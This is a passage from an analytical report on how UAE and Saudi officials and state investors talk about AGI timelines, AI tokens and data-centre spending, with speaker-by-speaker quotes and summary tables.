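Peng Xiao is the only one of these speakers who plainly forecast AGI. He did so at Gitex, Dubai's annual technology fair, soon after G42 unveiled Condor Galaxy, a supercomputer in the United States. This was apparently in October 2023, since he mentioned a new flare-up of fighting in the Middle East. Gibson, reporting from the fair, quotes him as saying that AGI "will be the next major milestone" and the beginning of "even greater things". He defined AGI as AI that matches all of human intelligence instead of mimicking it, and Gibson reports that he believed it was achievable within the next decade, or by about 2033.

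This statement meets the test of adoption better than anything else he or the ministers have said, because he used the term AGI and accepted a rough date. He did not credit a developer, although G42 began a partnership with OpenAI that year and he had probably heard its views. He said reaching AGI would take "brainpower, muscle and food", meaning scientists, computers such as Condor Galaxy, and data. He therefore presented supercomputers at least partly as a means to AGI, but he did not argue that G42 had to build them by a certain year because AGI was coming. He also rejected the idea of a winner-takes-all race, and said G42 was opening its machines to the world while some large cloud companies were hoarding theirs.

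His forecast also differed from what the Americans said later. In 2024 or early 2025, Musk, Amodei and Altman all gave dates several years earlier than 2033.

Peng has also long made a more conventional economic case. In *Peng Xiao*, an undated Oxford Business Group interview, he said Abu Dhabi was moving from an extractive economy to one based on knowledge, and that he wanted the country to be independent "in the digital domain". At Gitex in 2024, he attributed the UAE's early interest in AI to its commitment to the national economy, according to Aletihad's *UAE was among first countries to see AI's potential*.

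In Davos in January 2025, days after Trump took office, Peng Xiao said that the world was on the way to building an "intelligence grid" alongside the electricity grid, according to GZERO Media's *We're on path to building an intelligence grid, says Peng Xiao*. He has used the comparison ever since. In it, data centres are the power stations, which turn electricity into tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Networks carry the tokens to hospitals, schools and offices, which use as much intelligence as they need without owning a data centre. Peng calls the result a "super utility" and wants it to reach everyone. In Zawya's *Explaining the Intelligence Grid*, he pointed out that millions of people in poorer countries still lack reliable electricity more than 140 years after its invention, and said that the builders of AI "cannot afford to repeat that mistake".

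Comparing AI to electricity suits a country that already sells energy. It also changes the reason for building, since a power company plans around demand, cost and coverage and doesn't need to know when someone will invent a better kind of electricity. The analogy is weakest for AGI, because a machine that could do most intellectual work might plan, argue and take people's jobs, which electricity does not do. G42's spokesperson told Zawya that the grid was meant to augment workers, not replace them. That aim fits a utility but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI.

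Soon after the campus deal, Peng announced a "golden age of intelligence" at a G42 summit that Altman attended. He would have preferred "AI" to stand for "alternative intelligence" or "accelerated intelligence", according to the Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *Sam Altman, Brad Smith and 2,400+ attendees join G42’s ‘Supercharged’ AI summit*.

At Gitex in October 2025, in a conversation with Altman by video link, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, made his boldest claim since the deals. He said a frontier model was "already at the IQ level of Einstein – in fact, a collection of Einsteins", according to GITEX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman & G42 Group CEO Peng Xiao discuss future* (2025). G42 and OpenAI engineers were working out how such a model could serve a whole society, from basic health care to cybersecurity. He thought any government that wanted to succeed with AI should make it one of its top three priorities,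 perhaps the first. Thomas's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* quotes his warning to those who hesitate: "Either you choose to embrace it, or you will be just another user."

Peng's claim can be read as real belief in very powerful AI. His collection of Einsteins resembles Amodei's country of geniuses in a data centre. On a generous reading, he meets the first part of the test, and the second part, about timing, hardly applies because he described such AI as already here. He also used the claim to argue for urgency and for infrastructure.

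The case against is that he was talking about a product his company was helping to sell. An IQ score also measures performance on a certain kind of problem, not the ability to do most jobs. Altman was more careful in the same conversation, saying that such systems existed "in some small ways". Dayanand's *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about access, not algorithms* reports that Peng described AI agents as a way to amplify his staff ten to one, a "powerful productivity boost". This is a large claim, but it is about the productivity of people who keep their jobs.

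At the same event, it was OpenAI that brought up AGI by name. Rod Solaimani, its policy head for the region, called the UAE a "thought partner" in working out how AGI could benefit humanity, and said AGI had become "a multi-company, multi-government undertaking". In the same part of the programme, Andrew Jackson, G42's chief AI officer, explained which company would supply the cloud systems and which the network equipment. The organisers used Solaimani's phrase as a headline. G42 co-ran the programme and was evidently comfortable being associated with the term, even if its own executives were talking about something else.

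### Exporting intelligence instead of energy

In January 2026 Peng gave Bloomberg Television his most explicit reasons for continuing to spend, as Reddy (2026) reports in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*. Peng said some groups had called for a pause because they worried about jobs, the electricity that data centres use, and falling behind in a technological race that affected national security. He thought a pause "would be a mistake", because other countries would carry on and the US and its allies would lose influence and market share. He saw 2026 as a year to speed up investment.

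Peng answered by talking about demand and did not mention AGI, which many people who want a pause fear. He distinguished between training, in which a developer creates a model, and inference, in which the finished model answers its users. Only a handful of large companies would go on investing heavily in training, he said, while demand for inference "already far outstrips supply". The UAE would mainly supply inference, to customers who want answers from models that others have trained. A state that mainly wanted AGI might care most about where developers train models, because AGI would first appear there.

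He presented geography as the UAE's other advantage, since nearly four billion people live between Singapore and Milan, close enough for a data centre in Abu Dhabi to serve them with little delay. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai the following month, he put that delay at under 100 milliseconds. The audience was also told that the country's "AI factory" was meant to produce 100 trillion tokens a day. Gulf News' *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors* described this as a move from oil production to intelligence production. G42 planned a second kind of factory to produce AI agents for health care, education, law and energy, according to The National (2026). As an example of what was already under way, Peng cited AI for family doctors in Abu Dhabi.

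At the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, Peng said the UAE had an opportunity to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy, according to Abigael's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). He explained that the UAE hoped to use its computing capacity and infrastructure to strengthen its place in world AI as global demand for the technology grew, according to Aletihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لمجموعة «G42»: الإمارات تتجه من تصدير الطاقة إلى تصدير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

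A country that sells gas abroad gets the price of gas. If it instead uses gas, solar or nuclear power at home to produce AI tokens and sells those, it may also earn something from the chips, buildings and skills involved. Jensen Huang had described much the same conversion in Riyadh in May 2025. The business depends on foreigners wanting a great many tokens at a good price for many years. AGI would probably raise demand, but the plan can succeed without it.

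Peng's summary does not include firm figures. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that G42's project announcement includes no export revenue forecast and names no overseas customers, and that the government has no official target for replacing energy exports with AI. The speech is therefore best treated as a statement of G42's ambition, though that ambition has some ministerial support. Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, the interior minister and a brother of the president, took part in the February session about moving from oil to intelligence, and Omar Al Olama had already called the UAE a future "factory of intelligence".

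### Omar Al Olama, from catastrophe to tokens

Al Olama, the minister for AI, sounded most alarmed in 2023. Speaking in Dubai that October, he said that AI's power was "unlike anything we've seen before" and that waiting 20 years to govern it would be too late. Cabral reports in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* that Al Olama feared governments would be too slow to prevent a "big catastrophe". He thought the dangers were too broad to pin down, though he mentioned military drones going wrong. He also argued that nobody could govern AI as a single thing, because self-driving cars and language models need different rules. In the Dubai Future Foundation's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, he similarly tells a CNN presenter that governments should regulate the uses of AI, and should agree on how to do so sooner than they did on climate change.

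A year later he warned that there was no time to wait for AI "to get out of hand". In *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*, Alomar reports that the minister compared AI with social media, which he said had been a problem by 2007 or 2008 and which governments were only now trying to fix. He was describing regulators who act fifteen years late, not a superintelligence that escapes human control. He also said that the problem was not new, since people had used technology for good and ill since "the advent of the technological age". This claim is nearly the opposite of his 2023 remark, and neither remark included a forecast of AGI.

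By April 2025, a few weeks before the deals, his emphasis had changed. He told a government retreat in Dubai that the UAE's ethos was "acceleration", meaning faster use of AI in the best way possible, without giving up regulation. The title of his speech included "The Next 5-10 Years", but Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reports him looking ahead to AI that is "frictionless" and to new companies that are all "AI-first". According to Circuit's *UAE pushes artificial intelligence use in all government agencies*, he also told the retreat that officials did not want AI "just for the sake of AI" and that it had to improve citizens' quality of life. The government would judge departments on how well they used it.

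He explained the building programme most fully on 4 December 2025, at an investors' conference in Abu Dhabi. Cabral (2025), in *UAE to produce 60 trillion AI tokens*, reports that he wanted the country to become the "world's factory of intelligence", producing 60 trillion tokens, or about 60% of the world's output. He did not say by when, or whether he meant per day. If he meant per day, G42's goal of 100 trillion two months later was as large as his estimate of the world's output.

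Al Olama called tokens "the currency of the future" and said they would bring better decisions, a better quality of life and higher productivity. As evidence, he cited energy production, where he said AI had saved about 500 million dirhams ($136 million). Asked in effect whether the 5 GW campus was a gamble, he said, "We are going to increase capacity as demand increases as well," and acknowledged that the campus could grow or shrink.

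Al Olama proposed to build in response to demand, which is the strongest evidence that he was not spending on the basis of a developer's timeline. Someone who expected AGI by 2029 would want to build ahead of demand, so that the machines were ready when it came. He answered fears of a bubble by comparing AI with the internet, which looked like a bubble over five years but not over twenty. If he had expected AGI in four years, he would not have needed to ask investors to be patient for twenty. These were his stated reasons, though he may have chosen them as safe arguments for a nervous audience.

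In July 2026 he spoke at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, days after a UN scientific panel had warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could fully understand. The National reports that he called for keeping AI from becoming tyrannical and making it "merciful and supportive". He proposed access for "the many", not just the few, infrastructure spread throughout the world, and an independent judiciary so that institutions such as the UN could shape AI's future. These remedies suggest that he was concerned about a small group controlling AI, although his words could also describe a machine with a will of its own. The remedies would protect people from such a group but would do much less against an AI that nobody controlled.

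Al Olama showed the most respect for what AI might become in his 2023 warning, but he did not mention AGI, give a date or connect the warning to data centres. In his token speech, he explained the spending in detail without appealing to AGI.

### Mohammad Al Gergawi's 25 years

Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, opens the World Governments Summit each February with a speech about the state of the world. Webster reports in *World Governments Summit* that in 2025 he looked back at the 25 years since 2000 and predicted that over the next 25, AI would move civilisation forward faster than at any stage in history. This is a sweeping, long-range vision, and he seems to have chosen 25 years to match the period he had just reviewed, not because of any estimate of technical progress.

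A year later, according to Khaleej Times' *'New kind of humanity'* (2026), he spoke of a turning point in human evolution and credited it to four forces: AI, advanced medicine, brain science and the digital environments in which billions of people now spend their time. He said AI's computing power would grow 800,000 or a million times in ten years and that AI could become a "contributing intelligence", adding a new layer to human thought. He also expected that AI could "soon" make all diagnoses without a physician.

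A millionfold increase in ten years is about fourfold every year, so this is a steep quantitative forecast. The remark about physicians goes further than most of what his colleagues have said, since diagnosis is difficult intellectual work. But it covers only one profession, far short of most, and he gave no date beyond "soon". He attributed the upheaval in labour markets and pensions to longer lives, not to machines doing people's jobs, and concluded that governments should redesign themselves. His remarks fail the questions about date, developer and spending, and pass the first question only on a very loose reading of "contributing intelligence".

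### Half of government in two years

The nearest deadline is for public administration. In April 2026 the federal government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, or by about April 2028. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, reviewed progress on 12 May. protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". Sheikh Mohammed said the aim was to improve services, support decisions and serve people around the clock. The government later launched its first group of agents, for procurement, tax audits, technical support and "customer happiness", according to protocol.dubai.ae.

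The target of moving half of the government's work to AI suggests that the UAE sees the technology as more than a fad, as does its June 2025 announcement that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. But the target does not depend on AGI. Auditing tax returns and answering complaints are limited tasks with clear rules, so the government could succeed with the models of 2026. It will also decide for itself what counts as a sector that has moved to AI, so it could declare success without much change.

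That October, Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, set a different kind of target. He wanted the city at the center of the great changes AI was leading, and approved a goal of attracting more than 1,000 AI companies by 2030, according to Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026). Amodei's outer limit for powerful AI is also 2030, but governments commonly use that year for their plans.

| Speaker or body | When | Claim or promise | Kind of date |
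|---|---|---|---|
| Peng Xiao | Apparently October 2023 | AGI within a decade, by about 2033 | Forecast of AGI |
| Al Gergawi | February 2025 | AI speeds up civilisation over 25 years | Long-range vision |
| Al Olama | April 2025 | AI multiplies the nation's potential in 5 to 10 years | Long-range vision |
| Abu Dhabi government | October 2025 | An AI-enabled government by 2027 | Administrative target |
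| Al Gergawi | February 2026 | Up to a million times more computing power in ten years | Technical forecast, not of AGI |
| Federal government | April 2026 | AI agents in half of government within two years | Administrative target |
| Sheikh Hamdan | October 2026 | More than 1,000 AI companies in Dubai by 2030 | Administrative target |

### Did the language change in 2026?

Emirati officials' descriptions of where AI is heading changed in some ways as the models improved. Agents went from a topic at conferences to part of a federal plan with a deadline. Al Gergawi shortened his timeline from 25 years to ten, and for doctors he said "soon". At the October 2026 conference where Peng spoke about exporting intelligence, the minister of state for AI told the audience to expect disruption in the public and private sectors. That message was less reassuring than Al Olama's promise of frictionless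 AI eighteen months earlier.

Some of the language that looks new was already in use in late 2025. Peng spoke of a superhighway of tokens in October, and Al Olama of a token factory in December. The vocabulary of factories and tokens is closer to Huang's than to Altman's, although Peng compared AI to the electricity grid four months before Huang made a similar comparison in Taipei.

Emirati officials raised their assessment of existing AI more than they moved up any date for AGI. In 2023 Peng stressed that generative AI could only "mimic" human thinking and that AGI was the milestone ahead. Two years later he thought the models had reached Einstein's level. In January 2026 Sheikh Nahyan bin Mubarak, the minister of tolerance, told a summit in Abu Dhabi that it was already evident that machines could think. These officials may well believe in very powerful AI, but they do not treat it as a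 future event that the country must prepare for by a certain year.

Sheikh Nahyan also said that machines might learn and reason, but "only humans can exercise judgment", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. A believer in AGI would probably reject that limit. Three months later the federal government announced its plan for agents that would make decisions independently. As minister of tolerance, Sheikh Nahyan has little say over data centres or tax audits, so the difference may only show that the Emirati cabinet has no agreed view of what AI will be able to do.

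## How do Saudi officials describe where AI is heading, and when?

Saudi Arabia's Research, Development and Innovation Authority, a government agency, has set a goal of AGI by 2050. Its acting head, Mohammed Alotaibi, presented the goal in February 2025 at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh, three months before the deals with Nvidia and AMD. According to Middle East AI News' *AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals* (2025), it is one of three national "moonshots". The other two are five "cognitive cities" that run on AI and data, by 2040, and a quantum computer that works despite errors, by 2045.

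The goal is for the kingdom to develop its own "aligned" AGI, meaning AGI that does what people intend. This doesn't rule out an American company developing AGI first, but it fits badly with the forecasts developers were making that winter. Altman had just said that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029, and a government that believed him would be unlikely to aim to produce its own version two decades later. The authority may have discounted his forecast or never considered it. The three moonshots are spaced exactly five years apart, which suggests a planning exercise more than an estimate of when each technology would be ready.

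The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has also published a study, *Foresight on the Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*. Al Riyadh Daily's report on it, *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence*, is undated, but the study mentions Stargate, so it dates from January 2025 or later. SDAIA wrote that AGI was emerging and that the world was entering a crucial phase. It reported that some experts expect AGI by 2030 and others between 2040 and 2060, without endorsing either estimate. It concluded that countries needed to coordinate on regulation because their approaches differed and they had no rules specific to AGI. Leaders MENA's report on the study also mentions the kingdom's efforts to build a framework for safe AI.

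At least one part of the Saudi state therefore knew the developers' dates and thought them worth printing. If ministers do not talk about AGI, it is probably not because nobody in Riyadh has heard of it. (The government did not write the AGI paper launched at the 2024 Global AI Summit in Riyadh. That came from a consultancy, according to Zawya's *Boston Consulting Group unveils comprehensive evaluation of artificial general intelligence* (2024).)

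SDAIA's other statements are about AI that already exists. Its deputy president, Sami Muqeem, said at a UN event in New York that AI was no longer a future ambition but a present reality in factories, farms, finance and hospitals, according to Okaz. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI* describes a report by the authority on AI agents, which includes a roadmap for using them in different sectors.

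### The crown prince's shortage of workers

In the Oval Office on 18 November 2025, Mohammed bin Salman gave his reasons for wanting AI. He had just told Trump that Saudi Arabia would raise its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and a reporter asked whether the kingdom could afford that with oil in the mid-$60s a barrel. The crown prince answered that these were real opportunities and gave chips as an example. He said Saudi Arabia had a "huge need of computing power" and would spend around $50 billion on semiconductors in the short term and hundreds of billions in the long term, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia* (2025).

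When another reporter asked how AI would serve Vision 2030, he said that a lack of workers could be one of the kingdom's long-term problems, and that to keep the economy growing it would need "a lot of computing power to replace jobs in the long term".

This is a more ambitious view of AI than most Gulf officials have offered. The crown prince expected machines to take over enough jobs to affect national output, which better public services and a knowledge economy don't require. He also gave this as the reason to buy chips. His argument that the country must have computers to run the machines that will do people's work resembles part of a case for spending on AGI.

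He did not say how many jobs he had in mind, or which ones, and software could fill many gaps in offices and call centres without matching people at most intellectual work. He gave no date beyond "long term" and cited no developer. The shortage he described also involves many migrants who do manual work, such as construction, and computing power cannot replace them without robots. He was also speaking while his government was negotiating for American chips, so he had a reason to make Saudi demand sound large.

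A ruler can say this more easily in Saudi Arabia than in most countries, because foreigners hold so many of the jobs. But PIF had advertised the kingdom's young and skilled population when it launched Humain that May. The two statements are compatible if machines mainly replace workers the kingdom would otherwise bring in from abroad, though he did not limit his answer to those workers.

The next day Elon Musk took the idea much further at an investment forum in Washington, in a session with Jensen Huang chaired by Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister. Musk predicted that money would stop being relevant, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'* (2025). In the Saudi ministry's summary, MCIT's *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025), he said more mildly that technology could make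 many jobs optional "in the future". The ministry reports that Alswaha presented Saudi work on new materials and on tiny robots to treat genetic diseases, but not whether he agreed with Musk.

Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of PIF, also chairs an institute that has hosted discussions of superintelligence, but he has not joined in. The institute runs the Future Investment Initiative, the Riyadh conference where Masayoshi Son predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would arrive by 2035. The October 2025 programme included a session on whether superintelligence could save or harm humanity, according to FII Institute's *FII9 Executive Report* (2025). In his foreword to the report, Al-Rumayyan warned instead that inequality could widen "as AI adoption accelerates". He also told delegates that three in four people worried AI would widen the education gap between those with and without access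 to it. In both cases he was treating AI as a useful service that people might miss out on, like schooling or broadband. He could think of AI this way and still believe in superintelligence, but he was not making a prediction like Son's.

### Alswaha's intelligence age

Alswaha uses the grandest language of the Saudi ministers. In April 2024 he told a World Economic Forum meeting in Riyadh that humanity was at a turning point, moving from the industrial revolution to an "intelligence revolution". He said "talents and leaders" who did not master AI within six or seven years would become irrelevant in their industries, according to Arab News' *Humanity at a turning point, Saudi minister tells WEF meeting in Riyadh* (2024).

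Alswaha's deadline falls in 2030 or 2031, about when Amodei expects powerful AI to exist at the latest. But Alswaha's advice to learn to use AI well makes most sense if AGI has not arrived by then, because once it has, that skill might not save anyone's job. He assumed that industries would still need people skilled in AI.

He supported the warning with numbers. He said the world's output was worth $100 trillion, that $32 trillion of this came from the labour force, and that generative AI was already "augmenting" $1 trillion of that. He predicted that the share would rise to 40% within five to seven years, then a moment later said 43%. The report of his speech gives no source for these figures. If the percentage applies to the $32 trillion, as he seems to have meant, AI would go from assisting $1 trillion of work to assisting about $13 trillion by around 2030, which would be extraordinarily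 fast. It would still not amount to AGI, because the total would include work that AI only helps people do, such as a lawyer having a chatbot check her contracts.

In Davos on 22 January 2026, Alswaha gave the $100 trillion figure a different meaning. He said Saudi energy had helped the industrial world create more than $100 trillion of value, and the kingdom now wanted to "help the world achieve the next $100 trillion by energizing the intelligence age". The transcript in Digital Watch's *Converging Technologies to Win* (2026) contains no source for the figure and no target year.

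The next $100 trillion is best read as a slogan about the size of the opportunity, since it isn't clear what the figure would measure. If he meant doubling the world's annual output, growth of 3% a year would do that in about 24 years. If he meant $100 trillion of extra output, added up year by year, the same growth would take about eight. Ordinary growth could meet either goal, regardless of AI. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ‘ideal partner’ in shaping next wave of intelligent age* (2026) put the figure near the top, but MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Is the World’s Ideal Partner to Bridge Computing Gap* (2026) left it out and referred instead to "the next wave of economic value".

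Alswaha explained the slogan more clearly at another session that week. He said energy was central to the 20th century and computing power defines the 21st, so the world's old energy gap has become a computing gap. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia a Trusted Global Partner in Building the AI Ecosystem* (2026) quotes him calling AI a "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. In this account, the kingdom's role is much like its old one, supplying what everyone else needs to produce things.

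The phrase could have come from OpenAI, since Altman published an essay called "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024. But Alswaha was talking about an intelligence revolution five months earlier, and the World Economic Forum used "the Intelligent Age" as the theme of its 2025 meeting. Altman's essay also suggested that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, a forecast Alswaha did not repeat.

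### An argument about AGI in Davos

On the Davos panel where Alswaha spoke of the next $100 trillion, Laura Tyson, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the pursuit of AGI. She said that the big American technology companies were racing each other to AGI and were "not even sure why." She did not consider five firms competing for AGI an industrial strategy, and she thought it was unclear who would buy enough of their product to justify the money they had raised. She found China's approach easier to understand because its companies released their models openly and the rest of the economy could use them.

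Alswaha claimed Tyson's position for Saudi Arabia rather than defend the race, in which Musk, one of the kingdom's partners, was competing. The moderator had teased Tyson for leaning towards China, and Alswaha said, "It's actually Saudi-leaning," because the kingdom combined "acceleration and adoption", meaning that a country should build AI and also make sure people use it. He said that building without users would bring "a couple of winters and bubbles", and that the few players who attended only to supply were putting more money into failing investments. When Tyson asked where the demand would come from, he replied, "To save lives," and described radiologists in a Saudi virtual hospital who could read more scans with the help of AI agents.

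Alswaha had heard the term AGI a minute earlier, in a form that invited an answer, but he chose to talk about how AI is used. He is therefore unlikely to have simply overlooked AGI, though he may have been avoiding a quarrel on stage. Someone in the audience then asked for predictions for the next ten years, which again left him free to choose his subject. He said that each dollar spent on infrastructure would bring 20 dollars of software, a modest prediction for 2036 compared with his talk of turning points in human history.

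Alswaha also endorsed using AI to assist workers rather than replace them, two months after the crown prince had said in the Oval Office that computing power would replace jobs. The two men may have meant much the same thing, since Alswaha promised that an AI assistant would make each worker ten times as productive, which would let employers hire fewer people.

### AI as a commodity

Khalid Al-Falih, then investment minister, made the most developed Saudi argument about where AI is heading on 20 January 2026, two days before Alswaha's panel. The organisers of his session described the leading AI nations as "racing to preserve dominance" (World Economic Forum, *AI Power Play, No Referees*, 2026). Al-Falih agreed there was a race and called AI "truly the transformation of this century". But he expected AI to become a commodity soon, meaning something buyers can get from many sellers at similar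 quality, and he did not think any company or country would monopolise it.

According to Arab News' *'AI race is on'* (2026), he said nobody could tell which country or company would lead in four or five years, so the kingdom would preserve its "optionality". He acknowledged that the United States was ahead. Saudi Arabia is strategically aligned with it but has also backed Chinese, Korean and Japanese companies. He wanted AI to spread worldwide, and the kingdom to supply some of it from data centres with cheap energy and good connections to Europe and Asia.

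Many people who expect AGI soon reach almost the opposite conclusion. They reason that AGI could do AI research, because that is intellectual work. The first company to have AGI could set thousands of copies to work on better AI while its competitors still relied on people. Its lead would grow with each new system until nobody could catch up. A country that believed this would try to identify which developer was going to win and get as close to it as possible before that lead developed. It would see little value in keeping its options open, because it would expect most of them to become worthless soon.

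If AI is a commodity, competitors copy each advance within months and any lead is temporary. Prices fall, and the profit goes to those who can produce AI cheaply or use it well. A buyer loses little by waiting and gains from having several suppliers. Saudi Arabia has cheap energy and plenty of land but no leading developer, so this future would suit it best. Al-Falih may have sincerely believed in it, but as investment minister he would have found it hard to promote a different forecast.

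Al-Falih's four or five years cover the period in which Altman and Amodei expected AGI to arrive. In Davos the same day, Amodei said, "AI is going to be incredibly powerful. It's just a question of exactly when." Someone who believes that a lead in AI will last would consider it crucial who is ahead in 2030, but Al-Falih treated that as an uncertainty to hedge against.

He could have held the view that AI will become a commodity and still expected AGI in 2029, with five companies selling it by 2030. He had to reject only the idea that the first company to build it would keep its advantage. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of Qualcomm, one of the kingdom's American suppliers, had expressed a similar view at PIF's conference in October, saying that "we don't yet know the eventual winners" in AI, according to FII Institute.

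Events in 2026 partly supported him. By September, Tareq Amin of Humain thought that open models, which anyone can download and run, were "absolutely reaching frontier levels". But in the same interview, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, Martin (2026) asked Amin about the US temporarily cutting people off from some models. AI would be an unusual commodity if one government could withhold the best models, although oil has been embargoed too. Amin's answer was to rely on open models, so that Humain was prepared "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way".

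### Tareq Amin's tokens

Amin, Humain's chief executive, has a business plan that suits a world where AI is a commodity. At a PIF forum in February 2026, he said the kingdom had all it needed to become the "world's largest AI token exporter". "AI is an energy game," he said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token exporter* (2026), and Saudi Arabia has affordable power, land, water and network connections. Humain would use the power to produce tokens and sell them abroad. Omar Al Olama had made a rival claim two months earlier, announcing that the UAE would produce most of the world's tokens.

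Commodity producers with the lowest costs can do very well, as Saudi Arabia has with oil, but they need to sell enormous volumes. Alswaha said at Davos that the kingdom had reached 11 cents per million tokens, apparently referring to the cost of production. If Humain sold tokens at that price, it would have to sell about 25 trillion a day to bring in $1 billion a year. Answers from the most capable models sell for much more, but the developer that owns the model will want a share. The plan depends on the world buying far more AI than it does now. AGI could bring that about, and so could ordinary chatbots and agents if enough companies learned to use them.

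In the same speech, Amin complained that companies had not learned. Citing an MIT report, he said that 90 to 95% of companies' generative AI trials were failing. "It is almost never about the technology," he said, according to Zawya (2026). "It is about mindset and execution." Companies did not know what problem they wanted AI to solve, their data was a mess, and they left AI to the IT department. Humain, by contrast, ran its own operations with more than 150 AI agents, which ran the payroll and had saved about 65 hours of manual coordination in arranging business travel.

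On this account, today's AI is good enough and managers are the obstacle, which gives customers a reason to buy computing now instead of waiting for a better model. The complaint is strange for anyone who expects AGI in a few years, because AGI could presumably organize a company's data and work out what the company wanted. Amin did call AI a "game-changing revolution", but his examples were travel bookings and salaries.

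He often measures Saudi Arabia against the United States and China. The third place he claimed in February was for operating systems; he said the kingdom would be the first country outside those two to sell its own. Martin describes the broader ambition as joining them as a global AI superpower, and Amin openly acknowledges the gap. He said Humain trained its Arabic model, Allam, on about 4,000 chips, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. "Eventually we will catch up, but we need a bit of time," he said, referring to the Middle East and Europe as well as his own company. Someone who expects the leaders in AI to keep their lead would worry that there may not be enough time to catch up.

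In the same interview, Amin was asked whether he was raising his target for data centres. He replied, "The world is underestimating what is going to come." This was his most suggestive remark and could be a hint at AGI, but he went straight on to say that the world did not have enough power capacity for the demand. He said he was not yet building faster, because lenders want to see signed customers first, but that he would if the crown prince asked. Neither the interview nor the reports of his February speech mention AGI. Amin says he is sold out, so he may not need to mention it to attract customers.

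Humain's plans have since grown, but they are no more explicit about AGI. In November 2026 the company announced that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would be available in Saudi Arabia in December. It also said it would own its "entire stack", meaning every layer from the machines to the software (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

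The four questions of the test of adoption separate the two agencies, which wrote about AGI, from the people who direct the money.

| Speaker or body | Term used? | Date accepted? | Developer credited? | Reason given for spending or acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research authority (Alotaibi) | AGI | 2050, its own goal | No | To guide national research |
| SDAIA study | AGI | Reports 2030 and 2040–2060, endorses neither | No, only "experts" | To prepare regulation |
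| Mohammed bin Salman | No, but computing will "replace jobs" | No, "long term" | No | Too few workers |
| Al-Rumayyan | No | No | No | To keep inequality from widening |
| Alswaha | No, "intelligence age" | No, only six or seven years to master AI | No | To supply computing and put it to use |
| Al-Falih | No | No | No | Cheap energy and a global market |
| Amin | No | No | No | Demand for tokens |

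### The claim that the kingdom is preparing for superintelligence

Some articles published after the May 2025 deals give a very different impression. *Saudi prepares for superintelligent AI to lead the future* describes Saudi Arabia as preparing for superintelligence and wanting to shape it. It cites the launch of Humain and the order for 18,000 Nvidia chips as evidence, but neither PIF nor Nvidia mentioned superintelligence when they announced them.

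The article closely resembles an Arab News opinion piece, *Superintelligent AI is coming and Saudi Arabia is ready*, and may derive from it. Both start with the same three chatbots and image generators, move on to superintelligence, and then present Humain and its chips as the Saudi response. Yousef Khalili, who wrote the opinion piece, is an executive at Quant, which develops "digital employee" technology. He holds no Saudi office, and the newspaper added its usual disclaimer that the views were his own.

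Khalili comes closer to passing the test than any of the officials. He uses the term "superintelligence" and reports that it could arrive in under five years if "global tech leaders" are right. He treats 2028 as a possible date and argues that countries that invest early will get ahead. The only Saudi official he quotes is Alswaha, on the need to help write technical standards instead of just following them. No official source for the claim about superintelligence's arrival has been found. The closest is the research authority's moonshot, which is for AGI, not superintelligence, and has a date 22 years later than Khalili's.

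## What reasons do the state investors give for their AI spending?

The Emirati and Saudi state investors explain their AI spending mostly by revenue, productivity and demand for computing. Only one of the statements discussed here, a joint announcement with an American start-up, uses the term AGI, and none includes a date for its arrival. Investors have more reason than ministers to care about that date, because it affects the value of data centers and shares in OpenAI.

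### MGX and three rival developers

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon's AI council established the company in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Tahnoon chairs MGX, and the heads of Mubadala and G42, Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Peng Xiao, sit on its board, so the company's stated reasons are good evidence of how Abu Dhabi's AI policymakers want to explain the spending.

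MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion and, unlike some other Abu Dhabi funds, seeks outside money. In July 2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion of commitments from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX said the fund made "disciplined investments in differentiated and restricted opportunities", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. In a Bloomberg Television discussion posted on Dailymotion, a journalist compared MGX to a venture or buyout fund, whose partners keep a share of the profits. Managers paid this way have a financial reason to want share prices to rise, regardless of Tahnoon's views on AGI.

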